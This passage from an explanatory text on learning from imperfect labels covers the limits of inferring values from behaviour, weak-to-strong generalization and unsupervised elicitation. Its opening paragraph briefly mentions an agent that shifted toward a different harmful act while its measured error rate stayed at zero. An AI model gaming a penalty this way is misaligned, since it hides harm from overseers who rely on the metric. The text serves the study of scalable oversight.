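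Engineers have to search for misses in the places where misses are most likely. Good places to start are situations unlike those in the original log, steps just before a complaint or an accident, and any behaviour that has become much more common since the penalty was introduced. In the three-act example, the agent's sudden preference for the second harmful act would have been easy to see, even though the measured undesirable ratio was zero.

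### What behaviour can't show about values

All these methods need some way to tell a person's mistakes from their values. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't provide one. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is how the person turns wants into actions:

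$$p(R) = \pi$$

Observers see only the policy $\pi$, and many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Suppose a labeller always marks silent installation logs as desirable. They may want the installation to succeed and wrongly believe that silence means success, they may like short logs, or they may want the installation to fail and choose the wrong label every time. The labels are the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help tell the cases apart.

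Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out wrong explanations of a person's behaviour by preferring the simplest one. Some clearly wrong explanations, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true account of human values and errors is probably more complicated.

This result rules out learning values from behaviour without further assumptions, but in practice developers can make reasonable ones. If the labeller sees the hidden error message and changes the label, most people would accept that the original label was a mistake. That judgement assumes that better-informed verdicts are closer to what the person wants, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the labels. The remedies above also rest on assumptions. For example, Dawid and Skene's method assumes independent errors, and inverse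 reward design assumes a competent designer. Developers should state these assumptions and check them where they can.

### Models that outperform their labels

A capable model may learn what the labeller meant despite the labeller's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this by having a small language model label data for a much larger one. The larger model usually outperformed its labeller. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an extra loss term that reinforced its own confident answers.

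They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{labeller's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{labeller's accuracy}}$$

If a labeller is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the first student has recovered half the gap between the labeller and the second student. Results were much weaker on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the task closest to labelling behaviour.

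The likely explanation is that the large model can already do the task, and the labels mainly specify which task to do. Later work supports this. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), models generated their own labels by searching for answers that were consistent with one another. On several tasks, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. But the method can't recover a standard that the model has no basis for predicting, such as one person's private taste.

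The benefit also depends on the model and the labeller having different weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the trained model gains more when its knowledge complements the labeller's, and that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested worked reliably on harder data, including cases where some other feature stood out more than the truth. Proxy labels create such cases, because the visible sign is often easier to learn than the harm.

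Aurora is unlikely to benefit in this way because it learns only from network data and starts with no information about what an engineer would consider undesirable. A decision tree can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, but only by averaging out scattered mistakes.

Developers may find it hard to confirm that a model has outperformed its labels. Burns and colleagues could measure the improvement because they had the correct answers. A developer with only the flawed labels would see that the model sometimes disagrees with them, but would need better evidence from another source to know whether the model or the label was right.
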